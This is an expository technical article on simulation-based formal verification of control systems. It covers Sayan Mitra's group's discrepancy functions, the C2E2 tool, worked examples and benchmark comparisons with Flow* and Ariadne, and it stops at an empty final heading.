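# Sayan Mitra's simulation-based verification: discrepancy functions and the C2E2 tool

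## How finitely many simulations can prove a system safe

Simulation-based verification is a way to prove that a control system, such as the software that brakes a car, cannot reach a dangerous state within a set time. It simulates the system from a finite number of starting conditions and uses a mathematical bound to extend each result to all nearby starting conditions. Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed one version of the method between 2013 and about 2017 with Parasara Sridhar Duggirala, Chuchu Fan, Mahesh Viswanathan and others. The group also built C2E2, a tool that implements the method.

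Others had tried to get proofs from simulations before Mitra. Girard and Pappas's *Verification Using Simulation* (2006) showed that finitely many runs can settle the safety of certain linear systems, and bounded the number of runs needed. Donzé and Maler's *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2007) presented an algorithm with a main loop much like Mitra's, but its practical form gave a strict guarantee only for affine equations (linear equations that may also include a term independent of the state). *Robust Test Generation and Coverage for Hybrid Systems* (2007), by Julius, Fainekos and colleagues, computed how large a neighbourhood of starting points a single test run can represent. Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan's *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions* (2013) extended the guarantee to nonlinear equations, but required the user to supply a bound on how far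 two neighbouring runs can drift apart.

### The question, and why testing cannot settle it

The model describes the state of the system as a list of numbers (positions, speeds, fuel flow) and gives a differential equation for how those numbers change. From each initial state, the equation determines a single path through time, called a trajectory. Engineers rarely know the initial state exactly, so they specify a set of possible initial states, along with a set of unsafe states and a time limit. Bounded-time safety means that no trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set before the limit. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) studies emergency braking among cars in one lane. The initial set consists of ranges for the cars' speeds and the gaps between them, and a state is unsafe if two cars are less than two metres apart.

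A test or a simulation follows one trajectory. If that trajectory hits the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. If it doesn't, infinitely many other initial states remain unchecked, no matter how many more simulations are run. Test-driving has a similar statistical problem. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate by the safety engineer Philip Koopman that it could take hundreds of billions of miles on the road to show that a fleet's rate of catastrophic failures is acceptably low. Waymo and Tesla had driven around 100 million miles when Fan and colleagues wrote.

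The direct alternative would be to compute every state the system can reach and check whether any are unsafe, but no general algorithm for this exists. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan explain in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* that whether a system can reach a given set is undecidable even for polynomial differential equations in three variables. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains some, the result is inconclusive, because the unsafe states in it might all be unreachable.

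Mitra's method computes its over-approximation as a reachtube. This is a sequence of sets, one per short time interval, that together contain all trajectories from a set of initial states. The method builds the reachtube from a validated simulation, which is a list of small regions, each guaranteed to contain the true trajectory throughout its time interval. An ordinary numerical solver returns only approximate points, with no bounds on the trajectory between them. Duggirala and colleagues used a validated solver called VNODE-LP, which computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers so that the ranges contain the rounding errors. If a region is wider than the user allows, the solver takes shorter time steps.

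### The loop

1. Cover the initial set with finitely many balls of some radius.
2. Run a validated simulation from the centre of each ball.
3. Bloat each simulation. That is, widen its regions by the greatest distance to which a trajectory starting anywhere in the ball can have drifted from the central one. The discrepancy function, the drift bound that is the subject of the next section, supplies this distance. The result is a reachtube for the whole ball.
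4. Compare the reachtube with the unsafe set. If they do not meet, cross the ball off. If some region of the *unbloated* simulation lies entirely inside the unsafe set, stop and answer "unsafe", with that simulation as the counterexample. If neither holds, replace the ball with smaller ones of half the radius and go back to step 2.
5. When no balls are left, answer "safe".

The test for "unsafe" requires a whole region to lie inside the unsafe set because the solver does not determine where in the region the true trajectory runs. A region that only partly overlaps the unsafe set might do so because of numerical error. Duggirala and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the region must still fit inside the unsafe set after bloating. If it does, every trajectory from the ball is unsafe, and the answer holds even if the centre of the ball lies slightly outside the set of initial states.

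The one-variable equation $x' = -x$ illustrates the loop. A trajectory that starts at $x_0$ has state $x_0e^{-t}$ at time $t$, so every trajectory decays towards zero. Suppose the initial states run from 0.8 to 1.2, the unsafe set is everything at or above 1.3, and the time limit is 2. The system is clearly safe, since no trajectory starts above 1.2 and all of them decay, but the loop has to establish this from simulations.

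One ball covers the initial set, with centre 1.0 and radius 0.2. Suppose that the only drift bound to hand is a crude one, which says that the distance between two trajectories grows at most by the factor $e^t$. (This bound comes from the size of the coefficient in the equation and ignores its sign.) The upper edge of the tube is then

$$e^{-t} + 0.2\,e^{t}.$$

It starts at 1.2, dips below 0.9, then climbs, crossing 1.3 at about $t = 1.72$ and ending at 1.61, so the check fails. The simulation itself never comes near the unsafe set, so the result is not "unsafe" either, and the loop halves the ball.

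The two new balls have centres 0.9 and 1.1 and radius 0.1. The upper edge of the tube around the second is $1.1e^{-t} + 0.1e^{t}$, which starts at its maximum of 1.2 and ends at 0.89. The upper edge of the other tube is always lower. With reasonably short time steps, both tubes avoid the unsafe set, and the loop returns "safe" after three simulations in total.

A better drift bound would have made halving unnecessary. The distance between trajectories of this equation actually shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$. With that bound, the upper edge of the first tube is $1.2e^{-t}$, which never rises above 1.2, so a single simulation proves the infinitely many trajectories safe.

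The method of bloating also affects how many simulations are needed. The calculation above uses a new width for each time interval, as Fan and Mitra describe in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015). The pseudocode of Duggirala and colleagues uses one width throughout, the largest that the bound reaches up to the time limit. Under the crude bound, this width is 7.4 times the radius of the ball, even at the start. The same toy problem would then take 17 simulations, and the loop would have to halve the radius four times.

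### What a "safe" answer rests on

An algorithm is sound if its answers "safe" and "unsafe" are always correct. For this loop, the claim that a real system is safe rests on four premises:

- The simulation regions contain the true trajectory from each centre.
- The drift bound holds for every pair of trajectories to which the loop applies it.
- The balls cover all the initial states.
- The model matches the real system.

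Every initial state lies in one of the balls, because the balls cover the initial set. The trajectory from the centre of that ball stays inside the simulation regions. The trajectory from the initial state stays within the drift bound of that trajectory, and therefore inside the bloated tube. Since the tube doesn't intersect the unsafe set, every trajectory from the initial set is safe. This proves a property of the differential equation, and it applies to a real car only if the equation matches the car's behaviour.

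Some of the premises are more secure than others. Covering a bounded set with balls is elementary geometry. The simulation premise is only as secure as the solver. In their 2015 experiments, Fan and Mitra used MATLAB's built-in solver and treated its error setting as a proven error bound, though they planned to move to more rigorous solvers. Their "safe" results are therefore good evidence but, strictly, not proofs. The drift bound is the hard part, and most of the group's later work went into it. Simulations can't check the model, because they are computed from the model's own equation. Fan and colleagues say that the correctness of verification ultimately depends on the model.

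An "unsafe" answer requires fewer assumptions than a "safe" one. If a simulation region lies inside the unsafe set and the run began from a genuine initial state, the counterexample is valid even if the drift bound is wrong. Under the plain test in step 4, a wrong drift bound can make the loop miss a danger but not report a false one.

### When the loop stops

Soundness doesn't guarantee that the loop will ever return an answer, so the method needs a second guarantee. A system is robustly safe if its set of reachable states could be enlarged by some small distance in every direction and still miss the unsafe set. Duggirala and colleagues proved that the loop always finishes with "safe" on such systems, and with "unsafe" if some trajectory enters the unsafe set. This property is called relative completeness.

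The proof relies on the requirement that the drift bound shrink to zero as two initial states approach each other. Suppose the margin is $\varepsilon$. As the balls get smaller, the bloating shrinks, and the loop also reduces the simulation error. Eventually the two add up to less than $\varepsilon$ (the proof gets them down to three quarters of it), so every tube fits within the margin and the loop crosses off every ball. For unsafe systems, the proof assumes that the unsafe set is open, meaning that it does not include its own boundary. Any point where a trajectory is inside the set therefore has a small neighbourhood that is also inside it. Eventually some ball's centre is so close to the start of that trajectory that a whole simulation region fits in this neighbourhood.

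The loop may run forever on systems that are safe with no margin. With the unsafe set changed to everything strictly above 1.2, the toy example is still safe, because the highest trajectory starts at exactly 1.2 and falls. But under the crude bound, the ball that contains 1.2 always gives a tube that rises slightly above 1.2 during the first time interval. Halving the ball reduces this excess but never removes it. The loop can't report the system unsafe either, because no simulation region ever lies inside the unsafe set, so it keeps halving.

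In practice, software has to stop at some point. The 2013 version of C2E2 stopped once the balls had shrunk to $10^{-7}$ and reported that the system was not robust. Donzé and Maler had already built a cut-off into their algorithm. The user picks a precision, and the algorithm returns "uncertain" if it reaches that precision without a verdict. They note that "uncertain" is the only possible answer when the distance between the reachable states and the bad ones is exactly zero. This gap seems tolerable, because if a design is safe with no margin, the slightest error in the model could make it unsafe, and an engineer would want to change it anyway.

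### What the margin costs

Verification takes more computation as the margin shrinks, long before it reaches zero. Fan and Mitra measured this on a nonlinear model of a robot arm with four variables and a time limit of 10 seconds. They held the initial set fixed, at a diameter of 0.2, and moved the unsafe threshold for the arm's angle steadily closer to the angles the arm reaches.

| Unsafe if the angle exceeds | Answer | Simulations | Seconds |
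|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safe | 5 | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | safe | 9 | 0.61 |
| 2.18 | safe | 17 | 0.93 |
| 2.17 | safe | 29 | 1.43 |
| 2.15 | safe | 161 | 6.71 |
| 2.14 | unsafe | 45 | 2.00 |
| 2.13 | unsafe | 35 | 1.63 |
| 2.1 | unsafe | 1 | 0.27 |

Lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.18 roughly doubles the number of simulations. Lowering it by a further 0.03 multiplies the number by more than nine. Once the threshold is low enough that the system is unsafe, the number drops again, and at 2.1 the first simulation is a counterexample. Verification therefore takes the most simulations when the system is barely safe or barely unsafe, and a designer who can accept a generous margin needs very few.

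The number of variables is a harder problem. Duggirala and colleagues verified a model of several vehicles, each with four variables, and added vehicles one at a time. Three vehicles took 32 simulations, four took 64, five took 128 and six took 256. The largest case, with 24 variables, took 54 seconds. The balls were small enough from the start that the loop never had to halve any, so the doubling comes only from covering a set with more dimensions. If the doubling continued, twenty vehicles would need about four million simulations, which would take about ten days at the same fifth of a second per run.

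In the same paper, by contrast, a model of interconnected water tanks needed just four more simulations per extra tank, going from 76 for 18 tanks to 100 for 24 and 124 for 30. Those runs began with large balls, which the loop halved as needed. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test case, the middle of three starting sizes worked best: an initial radius of 0.5 led to 96 simulations, 0.2 to 17, and 0.01 to 120. Starting too large wastes simulations on tubes that are bound to fail, while starting too small uses many simulations where a few wide tubes would have been enough. Duggirala and colleagues left the search for the best starting size to future work.

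For linear systems, Girard and Pappas give an upper bound on the number of simulations in terms of the distance to the unsafe set. Mitra's course slides at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, *Data-driven verification*, still list the number of samples the algorithms need among the things "we don't know".

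## Discrepancy functions and how they differ from related bounds

In the 2013 version of the method, the user writes the drift bound into the model as an annotation, and the algorithm uses it without checking it. Duggirala and colleagues took the idea of annotations from software verification, where programmers annotate a loop with an invariant, a property that holds on every pass. A program verifier, however, normally checks the invariant before relying on it.

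### The definition

Write $\xi(x,t)$ for the state at time $t$ of the trajectory that starts at $x$, and $|x-x'|$ for the ordinary distance between two states. A discrepancy function $V(x,x')$ measures how far apart two states are. It comes with three further functions, $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta$, which Duggirala and colleagues call its witness. The conditions are:

- $V(x,x')$ is zero if the two states are identical and positive otherwise.
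- $\alpha_1(|x-x'|) \le V(x,x') \le \alpha_2(|x-x'|)$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are zero at zero, positive elsewhere, and grow without limit.
- $V(\xi(x,t),\xi(x',t)) \le \beta(x,x',t)$ at every time $t$, and $\beta$ shrinks to zero as $x'$ approaches $x$.

The definition allows a general $V$ because ordinary distance is sometimes an awkward yardstick. Two trajectories may move apart for a moment before they converge, while a suitably weighted distance between them shrinks the whole time. The functions $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ convert between $V$ and ordinary distance. If $V$ is simply the ordinary distance, they drop out, and what remains is

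$$|\xi(x,t)-\xi(x',t)| \le \beta(x,x',t), \qquad \beta(x,x',t)\to 0 \text{ as } x'\to x.$$

The inequality makes the loop sound, and the requirement that $\beta$ vanish makes it relatively complete. Suppose a user knows only that two trajectories never get more than 1,000 apart. Any "safe" verdict based on that bound would be correct, but the tube would stay 1,000 wide however small the balls became, so on most systems the loop would never finish.

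Most of the annotations in practice have an exponential form. In the paper that presented a later version of the group's tool, Duggirala, Mitra and colleagues, in *C2E2* (2015), ask the user for just two numbers, $K$ and $\gamma$, such that

$$|\xi(x,t)-\xi(x',t)| \le K\,|x-x'|\,e^{\gamma t}.$$

A negative $\gamma$ means trajectories converge, and a positive one allows them to diverge. $K$ allows for temporary growth. It must be at least 1, because at $t=0$ the two sides of the inequality are $|x-x'|$ and $K|x-x'|$.

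For a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax$, a computer can find such a bound. If $P$ is a symmetric matrix for which $V = (x-x')^TP(x-x')$ is positive whenever the states $x$ and $x'$ differ, then $V$ changes at the rate $(x-x')^T(A^TP+PA)(x-x')$. The largest ratio of this rate to $V$ is an upper bound on the exponential growth rate of $V$. For nonlinear systems, Duggirala and colleagues suggest searching for $P$ with convex optimisation software, but the search can fail.

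### Older bounds from control theory

The simplest source of a discrepancy function is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the right-hand sides of the equation at any two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. The distance between two trajectories then grows at a rate of at most $L$ times that distance, which gives $K=1$ and $\gamma=L$. The crude bound in the previous section's toy example was a Lipschitz bound. Almost every well-behaved model has a Lipschitz constant, at least on a bounded region, so a discrepancy function is rarely hard to find, though a tight one often is. Because $L$ can't be negative, a Lipschitz bound can't show that trajectories converge. $L$ can also be hard to compute. Algorithms exist for linear and polynomial equations and some trigonometric ones, but for others Duggirala and colleagues point to empirical estimates, and an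 estimate that is too low would make the verification loop unsound.

A contraction metric does record convergence. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine introduced the idea to control theory in 1998. It is a matrix $M$, which may vary with state and time, that defines a weighted distance under which all neighbouring trajectories approach each other exponentially. With $J$ for the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side), the condition is that

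$$J^TM + MJ + \dot M + \beta_M M$$

be negative semidefinite, meaning that it never gives a positive value when multiplied on both sides by the same vector. The number $\beta_M$ sets the speed of convergence. If a contraction metric exists, it yields an exponential discrepancy function with negative $\gamma$.

An incremental Lyapunov function also requires convergence, though not at an exponential rate. It is a function of two states that keeps falling along every pair of distinct trajectories. A discrepancy function may stay level or rise, which matters for systems as ordinary as one with a clock in it. One of the 2013 test cases is a controller that has to cope with an unknown constant $\theta$:

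$$x'=1,\qquad y'=-\sigma y+\theta-\hat\theta,\qquad \hat\theta'=\gamma y.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the controller's running estimate of $\theta$, and the designer chooses the positive constants $\sigma$ and $\gamma$. The annotation is a weighted sum of the squared gaps in $x$, $y$ and $\hat\theta$. Its rate of change is $-\gamma\sigma$ times the squared gap in $y$, so it never increases, which makes it a valid discrepancy function. The unknown $\theta$ cancels when one trajectory is subtracted from the other, so the bound holds for any value of $\theta$. Duggirala and colleagues call the annotation an incremental Lyapunov function, but strictly it isn't one, because $x$ rises at the same speed on every trajectory and a gap in $x$ never closes.

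The closest precursor is incremental forward completeness, a property that Majid Zamani and colleagues used in 2012. It bounds the distance between trajectories by a function of their initial distance and the time, without requiring them to converge, so it is nearly the same as the simplified definition above. The 2013 paper's main novelty is therefore the verification algorithm more than the bound.

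### Why sensitivity is only an estimate

Sensitivity analysis computes how the state of a single simulation at time $t$ would change if the initial state moved slightly. This sensitivity is a matrix $s(t)$ that starts as the identity and satisfies $s' = Js$, with $J$ evaluated along the simulation, so standard solvers can compute it alongside the trajectory. For an initial ball of radius $\epsilon$, the estimated width of the tube is $\|s(t)\|\,\epsilon$, where $\|s(t)\|$ is the largest factor by which $s(t)$ can stretch a vector.

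Donzé and Maler proved that this width is exact for affine equations. For nonlinear ones, they proved that the error is at most $M\epsilon^2$ for some constant $M$, but the method doesn't compute $M$, and the estimate can be too large or too small. For example, the trajectory of $x'=x^2$ from 1 reaches 2 at $t=0.5$, where the sensitivity is 4, so for a ball of radius 0.2 the estimated tube extends up to 2.8. But the trajectory from 1.2 reaches 3.0 at that time. If the unsafe set began at 2.9, a tool that relied on the estimate would wrongly report the system as safe. The estimate is still too small with a radius of 0.1, but the shortfall drops from 0.2 to about 0.04, as expected from an error proportional to $\epsilon^2$.

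Breach, a tool that Donzé later built on sensitivity analysis, has the same limitation. Duggirala and colleagues saw no wrong results when they ran it on some of their own test cases, so the estimate may well be good enough in practice, but it isn't a proof for nonlinear systems.

### One circuit, several bounds

How much the choice of bound matters is easiest to see on an example that Duggirala and colleagues carry through their paper, an electrical circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor:

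$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}.$$

The current $u$ oscillates and dies away. The Lipschitz constant is the norm of the matrix, 2.92, which gives the bound $e^{2.92t}$. For the contraction metric, the paper uses

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&0.5\\0.5&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad \beta_M=0.5.$$

The paper doesn't work out the resulting $K$ and $\gamma$, but they follow from $M$. The weighted squared distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.5t}$, so the weighted distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.25t}$. Converting to ordinary distance introduces a factor of at most $\sqrt{2.633/0.617}\approx 2.07$, the square root of the ratio of $M$'s eigenvalues, so the bound is $2.07e^{-0.25t}$. The table compares the two bounds with the exact worst case, calculated from the equation's solution.

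| Factor by which an initial gap can grow | At $t=1.2$ | At $t=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 33 | 4.8 trillion |
| Contraction metric | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Exact worst case | 0.75 | 0.00008 |

The verification task was to show that if $u$ starts between 3 and 5, with $v=0$, then $u$ stays at or below 3 from time 1 to 1.2. The loop began with balls of radius 0.1 and took 70 simulations with the Lipschitz bound and 10 with the contraction metric. Covering the initial range takes ten balls of that radius, so no ball needed halving with the contraction metric. An incremental Lyapunov function also took 10 simulations, as expected, because its matrix is half of $M$ and so defines the same weighted distance up to a constant.

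This time limit was short, and the Lipschitz bound gets much worse on longer ones. Keeping the tube's radius below 0.1 at $t=10$ would require initial balls with a radius of about $2\times10^{-14}$, far below the $10^{-7}$ at which the 2013 tool stopped.

### The 2013 benchmarks

Duggirala and colleagues compared their tool with Flow* and Ariadne, which compute over-approximations without bloating simulations. Flow* uses Taylor models, which Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, describe as polynomials in the initial state and time, widened by an interval. The polynomial approximates all the trajectories from a set at once, and the interval covers the error. As *Flow* (2013) explains, the tool chains these models into a "flowpipe" that contains every state the system can reach within the time limit, and checks it against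 the unsafe set. Ariadne computes reachable sets with geometric representations.

All the runs in the table below had a time limit of 10 in the model's own units.

| Model | Variables | Simulations | C2E2 (seconds) | Flow* (seconds) | Ariadne (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 36 | 1.56 | 10.54 | 56.57 |
| Brusselator (chemical reaction) | 2 | 115 | 5.26 | 16.77 | 72.75 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 17 | 0.75 | 8.93 | 98.36 |
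| Two coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 4 | 62 | 1.43 | 90.96 | 270.61 |
| Sinusoidal tracking | 6 | 84 | 3.68 | 48.63 | 763.32 |

C2E2 was between 3 and 64 times faster than Flow*, and at least 13 times faster than Ariadne. The settings for Flow* look fair because the error allowance was close to the largest that still produced a "safe" answer.

But C2E2, unlike the other tools, received a discrepancy function for each model, and the times leave out the work of finding it. For these five models, the functions came from published papers. The one for the jet engine, for instance, came from Aylward, Parrilo and Slotine's *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* (2006). The table therefore shows that checking safety is fast once someone has a good bound. An engineer verifying a new model would first have to derive that bound, so the table doesn't establish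 that C2E2 would be the fastest tool for the whole job.

### Errors in hand-made bounds

Deriving a bound by hand is also error-prone, even for experts. Two of the three worked examples in the 2015 tool paper contain mistakes. The arithmetic below is an independent check.

The first example is a recipe for linear systems $x'=Ax$. Duggirala and colleagues set $K$ to the norm of $A$, and $\gamma$ to the largest real part of any eigenvalue of $A$. For $x'=-0.1x$, this gives $K=0.1$ and $\gamma=-0.1$. (The formula that the paper prints for the norm would even make $K$ negative.) The recipe then claims that

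$$|\xi(x,t)-\xi(x',t)| \le 0.1\,|x-x'|\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

At $t=0$ this becomes $|x-x'|\le 0.1|x-x'|$, which is false for any two different states. The true gap is $|x-x'|e^{-0.1t}$, ten times the supposed bound at every $t$.

Such an error can produce a false proof. Suppose the initial states run from 0.8 to 1.2 and every state at or above 1.1 is unsafe. A quarter of the initial states are then already unsafe. If the loop covered the initial states with one ball of centre 1.0 and radius 0.2, it would widen the simulation by only 0.02. The tube would never rise much above 1.02, so the loop would return "safe".

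The recipe can't be right in general, because the norm of $A$ depends on the unit of time and $K$ must not depend on it. If time in this equation is measured in seconds, the same system in minutes is $x'=-6x$, and the recipe gives $K=6$, which is valid but loose. The 2013 paper's method, which uses the matrix $P$, gives the correct $K=1$ in either unit.

The error in the paper's third example is subtler. The equations are

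$$x'=1+x^2y-2.5x,\qquad y'=1.5x-x^2y-y.$$

Adding the equations for $x'$ and $y'$ cancels the nonlinear terms and leaves $(x+y)'=1-(x+y)$. For two trajectories with gaps $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, the sum $\Delta x+\Delta y$ therefore shrinks as $e^{-t}$. The paper proves this and concludes from it that $K=2$, $\gamma=0$ is a valid annotation. But large gaps can add up to zero, as they do for the states $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are 1.41 apart. The squared sum therefore fails the first condition of the 2013 definition, that $V$ be positive for any two different states.

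The annotation itself is also false for some states. Two trajectories that start very close to $x=1$, $y=9$ with the same value of $x+y$ give a counterexample. Their sums stay equal, and if $c$ is the shared sum, a small gap in $x$ grows at a relative rate of $2cx-3x^2-2.5$. This rate is 14.5 at the start and stays above 12 until $t=0.1$. By then the distance has more than tripled, but the annotation allows it at most to double. The bound may hold on some smaller region of states, but the paper's argument doesn't establish that.

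These mistakes don't show that any published verdict is wrong. But Duggirala and colleagues report that they obtained their benchmark annotations by the procedures these examples illustrate, so someone should recheck those annotations before treating the "safe" answers as proofs.

### Building a bound for a network from its parts

Large models make hand annotation impractical even when every derivation is correct. If each component of a network has several modes, the network has a mode for every combination of them, and each combination has its own differential equation. Huang and Mitra (2014), in *Proofs from simulations and modular annotations*, proposed annotating the components instead. A component's equation has the form $x'=f(x,u)$, where the input $u$ carries the states of its neighbours. Their input-to-state discrepancy bounds the gap between two of its trajectories by

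$$|x(t)-x'(t)| \le \beta(|x(0)-x'(0)|,t)+\int_0^t\gamma(|u(s)-u'(s)|)\,ds.$$

(Here $x'(t)$ is the second trajectory, and $\gamma$ is now a function.) The first term accounts for the difference in initial states, and the second for the accumulated effect of different inputs. Since one component's input is another's state, their bounds depend on each other. Huang and Mitra combine these bounds into a reduced model, a system of differential equations whose solution gives the width of the tube. The model has one variable per component, so a network of $N$ components with $n$ variables each needs only $N$ variables. Rewiring the components changes the reduced model but not the annotations.

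Modularity can make the bound looser. Consider two components with $x_1'=-x_1+0.5x_2$ and $x_2'=-x_2+0.5x_1$, each starting within $\delta$ of its simulated value. The true gap in each component is at most $\delta e^{-0.5t}$, which shrinks. With $\beta=\delta e^{-t}$ and $\gamma$ equal to half the input gap, the reduced model gives a bound of $\delta(2e^{-t}+e^{0.5t})/3$, which eventually grows. At $t=4$ it is about 18 times the true maximum. The bound is loose because the integral adds up past input differences as if their effects never faded, but in this system they do.

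The technique nevertheless made some very large models tractable. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Verification from Simulations and Modular Annotations*, applied it to networks of heart cells, in which each cell has 4 variables and 29 modes. Eight cells have $29^8$ combined modes, about 500 billion, but 29 annotations were enough. Checking that the eight cells' voltages stayed within a safe range took 73 simulations and about 40 minutes of computing. Five cells took 170 simulations but only 16 minutes.

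Someone still has to supply correct component bounds. Fan and Mitra pointed out in 2015 that Huang and Mitra's method reduced the number of bounds a user must supply but did not eliminate them. The 2020 paper *State Estimation of Continuous-time Dynamical Systems with Uncertain Inputs with Bounded Variation* corrects an earlier published lemma for computing a local version of input-to-state discrepancy.

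## Computing the bound automatically along each simulation

Fan and Mitra's 2015 algorithm replaces the hand-made annotation with a local discrepancy function, which holds only near one simulation. The algorithm builds this function with a separate growth rate for each short time interval. It still needs the equation's Jacobian and a Lipschitz constant, but these describe the right-hand side of the equation, which the user already has, whereas an annotation describes the trajectories, which usually have no formula.

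### One time step

Suppose that at the start of an interval of length $\tau$, every trajectory from the ball lies within a distance $\Delta$ of the simulation's current region, which is at most $\varepsilon$ across. The algorithm then does the following:

1. Compute a coarse distance $d=(\Delta+\varepsilon)e^{L\tau}$ from the Lipschitz constant $L$. Take the smallest convex set that contains the simulation's regions at both ends of the interval, and widen it by $d$. Call the result $S$.
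2. Evaluate the Jacobian $J$ at the centre of $S$, and find the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of its symmetric part, $(J+J^T)/2$.
3. Find an upper bound $e$ on how far $J+J^T$ can vary over $S$ from its value at the centre.
4. Set the rate to $b=\lambda+e/2$.
5. Replace $\Delta$ with $(\Delta+\varepsilon)e^{b\tau}$ and move to the next interval.

The rate $b$ can be negative, in which case the tube narrows. For the first section's toy equation, $x'=-x$, the Jacobian is $-1$ everywhere, so $b=-1$ and the algorithm automatically finds the tight bound $e^{-t}$. The Lipschitz bound, which made the loop halve its ball in that example, now matters only within a single step.

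To see why $b$ bounds the drift, let $y$ be the difference between two trajectories. By the mean value theorem, $y'=Ay$, where $A$ is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line between the two states. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}|y|^2 = y^T(A+A^T)y \le 2b\,|y|^2,$$

and the distance grows by at most the factor $e^{b\tau}$. The inequality holds because adding a symmetric matrix $E$ to another one moves each eigenvalue by at most the norm of $E$, so $\lambda+e/2$ is an upper bound everywhere in $S$.

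The coarse set $S$ keeps this argument from being circular. The algorithm needs the Jacobian at the states the trajectories pass through, which are the same states it must enclose, but the Lipschitz bound already guarantees that all the trajectories stay in $S$ during the interval, whatever $b$ turns out to be. $S$ is too wide to serve as the tube, so the algorithm uses it only to bound the Jacobian. Equations with terms such as $x^2$ have no Lipschitz constant that holds for all states, but one that holds on $S$ is enough, because until a trajectory leaves $S$, its distance from the simulated one stays below $d$, so it can never reach the edge of $S$.

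The equation $x'=x^2$, for which sensitivity analysis gave too narrow a tube, illustrates one step of the algorithm. With a starting point of 1, an initial radius of 0.2, $\tau=0.1$ and $L=3$, an exact simulation moves from 1 to 1.111. Then $d=0.27$, and $S$ runs from 0.73 to 1.381. The Jacobian is $2x$, which is 2.111 at the centre of $S$. The allowance for variation adds 0.651, so $b=2.762$ and the new radius is 0.264. This is a safe bound, because the true gap between the trajectories from 1 and 1.2 is 0.253 by then, whereas the sensitivity estimate of 0.247 is too small.

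Fan and Mitra proved that the verification loop remains sound and relatively complete with these computed bounds. Each rate is finite, so the drift bound still shrinks to zero as the size of the ball does.

### The choice of coordinates

The symmetric part of the Jacobian can give a poor rate even when $S$ is tiny. Fan and Mitra's example is an oscillator,

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1'\\x_2'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

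The system's trajectories follow ellipses on which $x_1^2+3x_2^2$ is constant, so the distance between any two never exceeds $\sqrt3$ times its initial value. But the symmetric part has eigenvalues 1 and $-1$, so the algorithm computes $b=1$, and its bound grows from a radius of 0.1 to about 2,200 after 10 time units.

The rate of 1 is correct for an instant, because the gap between two trajectories does grow that fast in some directions. The gap then changes direction and shrinks again. The algorithm stores only a radius, not the gap's direction, so it must use the growth rate of the worst direction at every moment.

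Stretching $x_2$ by $\sqrt3$ turns the ellipses into circles. In these coordinates, the distance between trajectories stays constant, so the rate is zero. Converting back to ordinary distance multiplies the radius by $\sqrt3$ once. For nonlinear models, Fan and Mitra compute such coordinates from the Jacobian along the simulation and recompute them as it changes. Each recomputation multiplies the radius by another conversion factor. Ten recomputations on the oscillator would multiply it by $(\sqrt3)^{10}=243$. To limit this growth, they recommend keeping the same coordinates for many time steps.

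### The 2015 tests

Fan and Mitra ran the algorithm with and without the coordinate change and compared it with Flow*. They placed the unsafe sets close to the reachable states so that proving safety would take many refinements. A dash in the table means that the run took more than 30 minutes.

| Model | Variables | Simulations, plain | Simulations, new coordinates | Seconds, new coordinates | Seconds, Flow* |
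|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 61 | 5 | 0.35 | 8.74 |
| Lorenz attractor | 3 | 3,105 | 570 | 13.99 | 53.4 |
| Coupled Van der Pol | 4 | 1,353 | 41 | 2.21 | 93 |
| Sinusoidal tracking | 6 | 753 | 185 | 13.2 | 258 |
| Fixed-wing drone | 7 | – | 321 | 20.8 | – |
| Helicopter (linear) | 28 | – | 585 | 67.7 | – |

The coordinate change helped most on the coupled oscillators, where it cut the number of simulations by a factor of 33. On the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system, the plain version took 72 seconds, longer than Flow*. The drone needed 321 simulations whether the time limit was 10, 50 or 100 seconds, so its running time grew only in proportion to the limit. The size of the initial set had a much larger effect. In a separate test with a different unsafe threshold, increasing the set's diameter from 36 to 50 raised the number of simulations from 129 to 24,001.

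These times leave out some manual work. Flow* needs only the differential equation, while Fan and Mitra supplied the Jacobian, a bound on the Lipschitz constant and a function that bounds how much each entry of the Jacobian varies. A mistake in any of these could make the drift bound wrong. The prototype also used MATLAB's unvalidated solver. Cyranka, Islam and colleagues left the publicly available prototype out of their comparison in *Lagrangian Reachability* (2017) because nobody had certified that the prototype's results were conservative.

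Fan and Mitra also extended the algorithm to components with inputs, to supply the bounds that Huang and Mitra's modular method requires. The lemma for this extension is false for systems that converge quickly. For example, if two trajectories of $x'=-10x+u$ start together but have inputs differing by 1, they are 0.063 apart after 0.1 time units, but the lemma's bound is only 0.039. The proof applies a full interval of decay to every input difference, although later ones have had less time to decay. The algorithm for systems without inputs doesn't use this lemma.

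### Searching for the best distance

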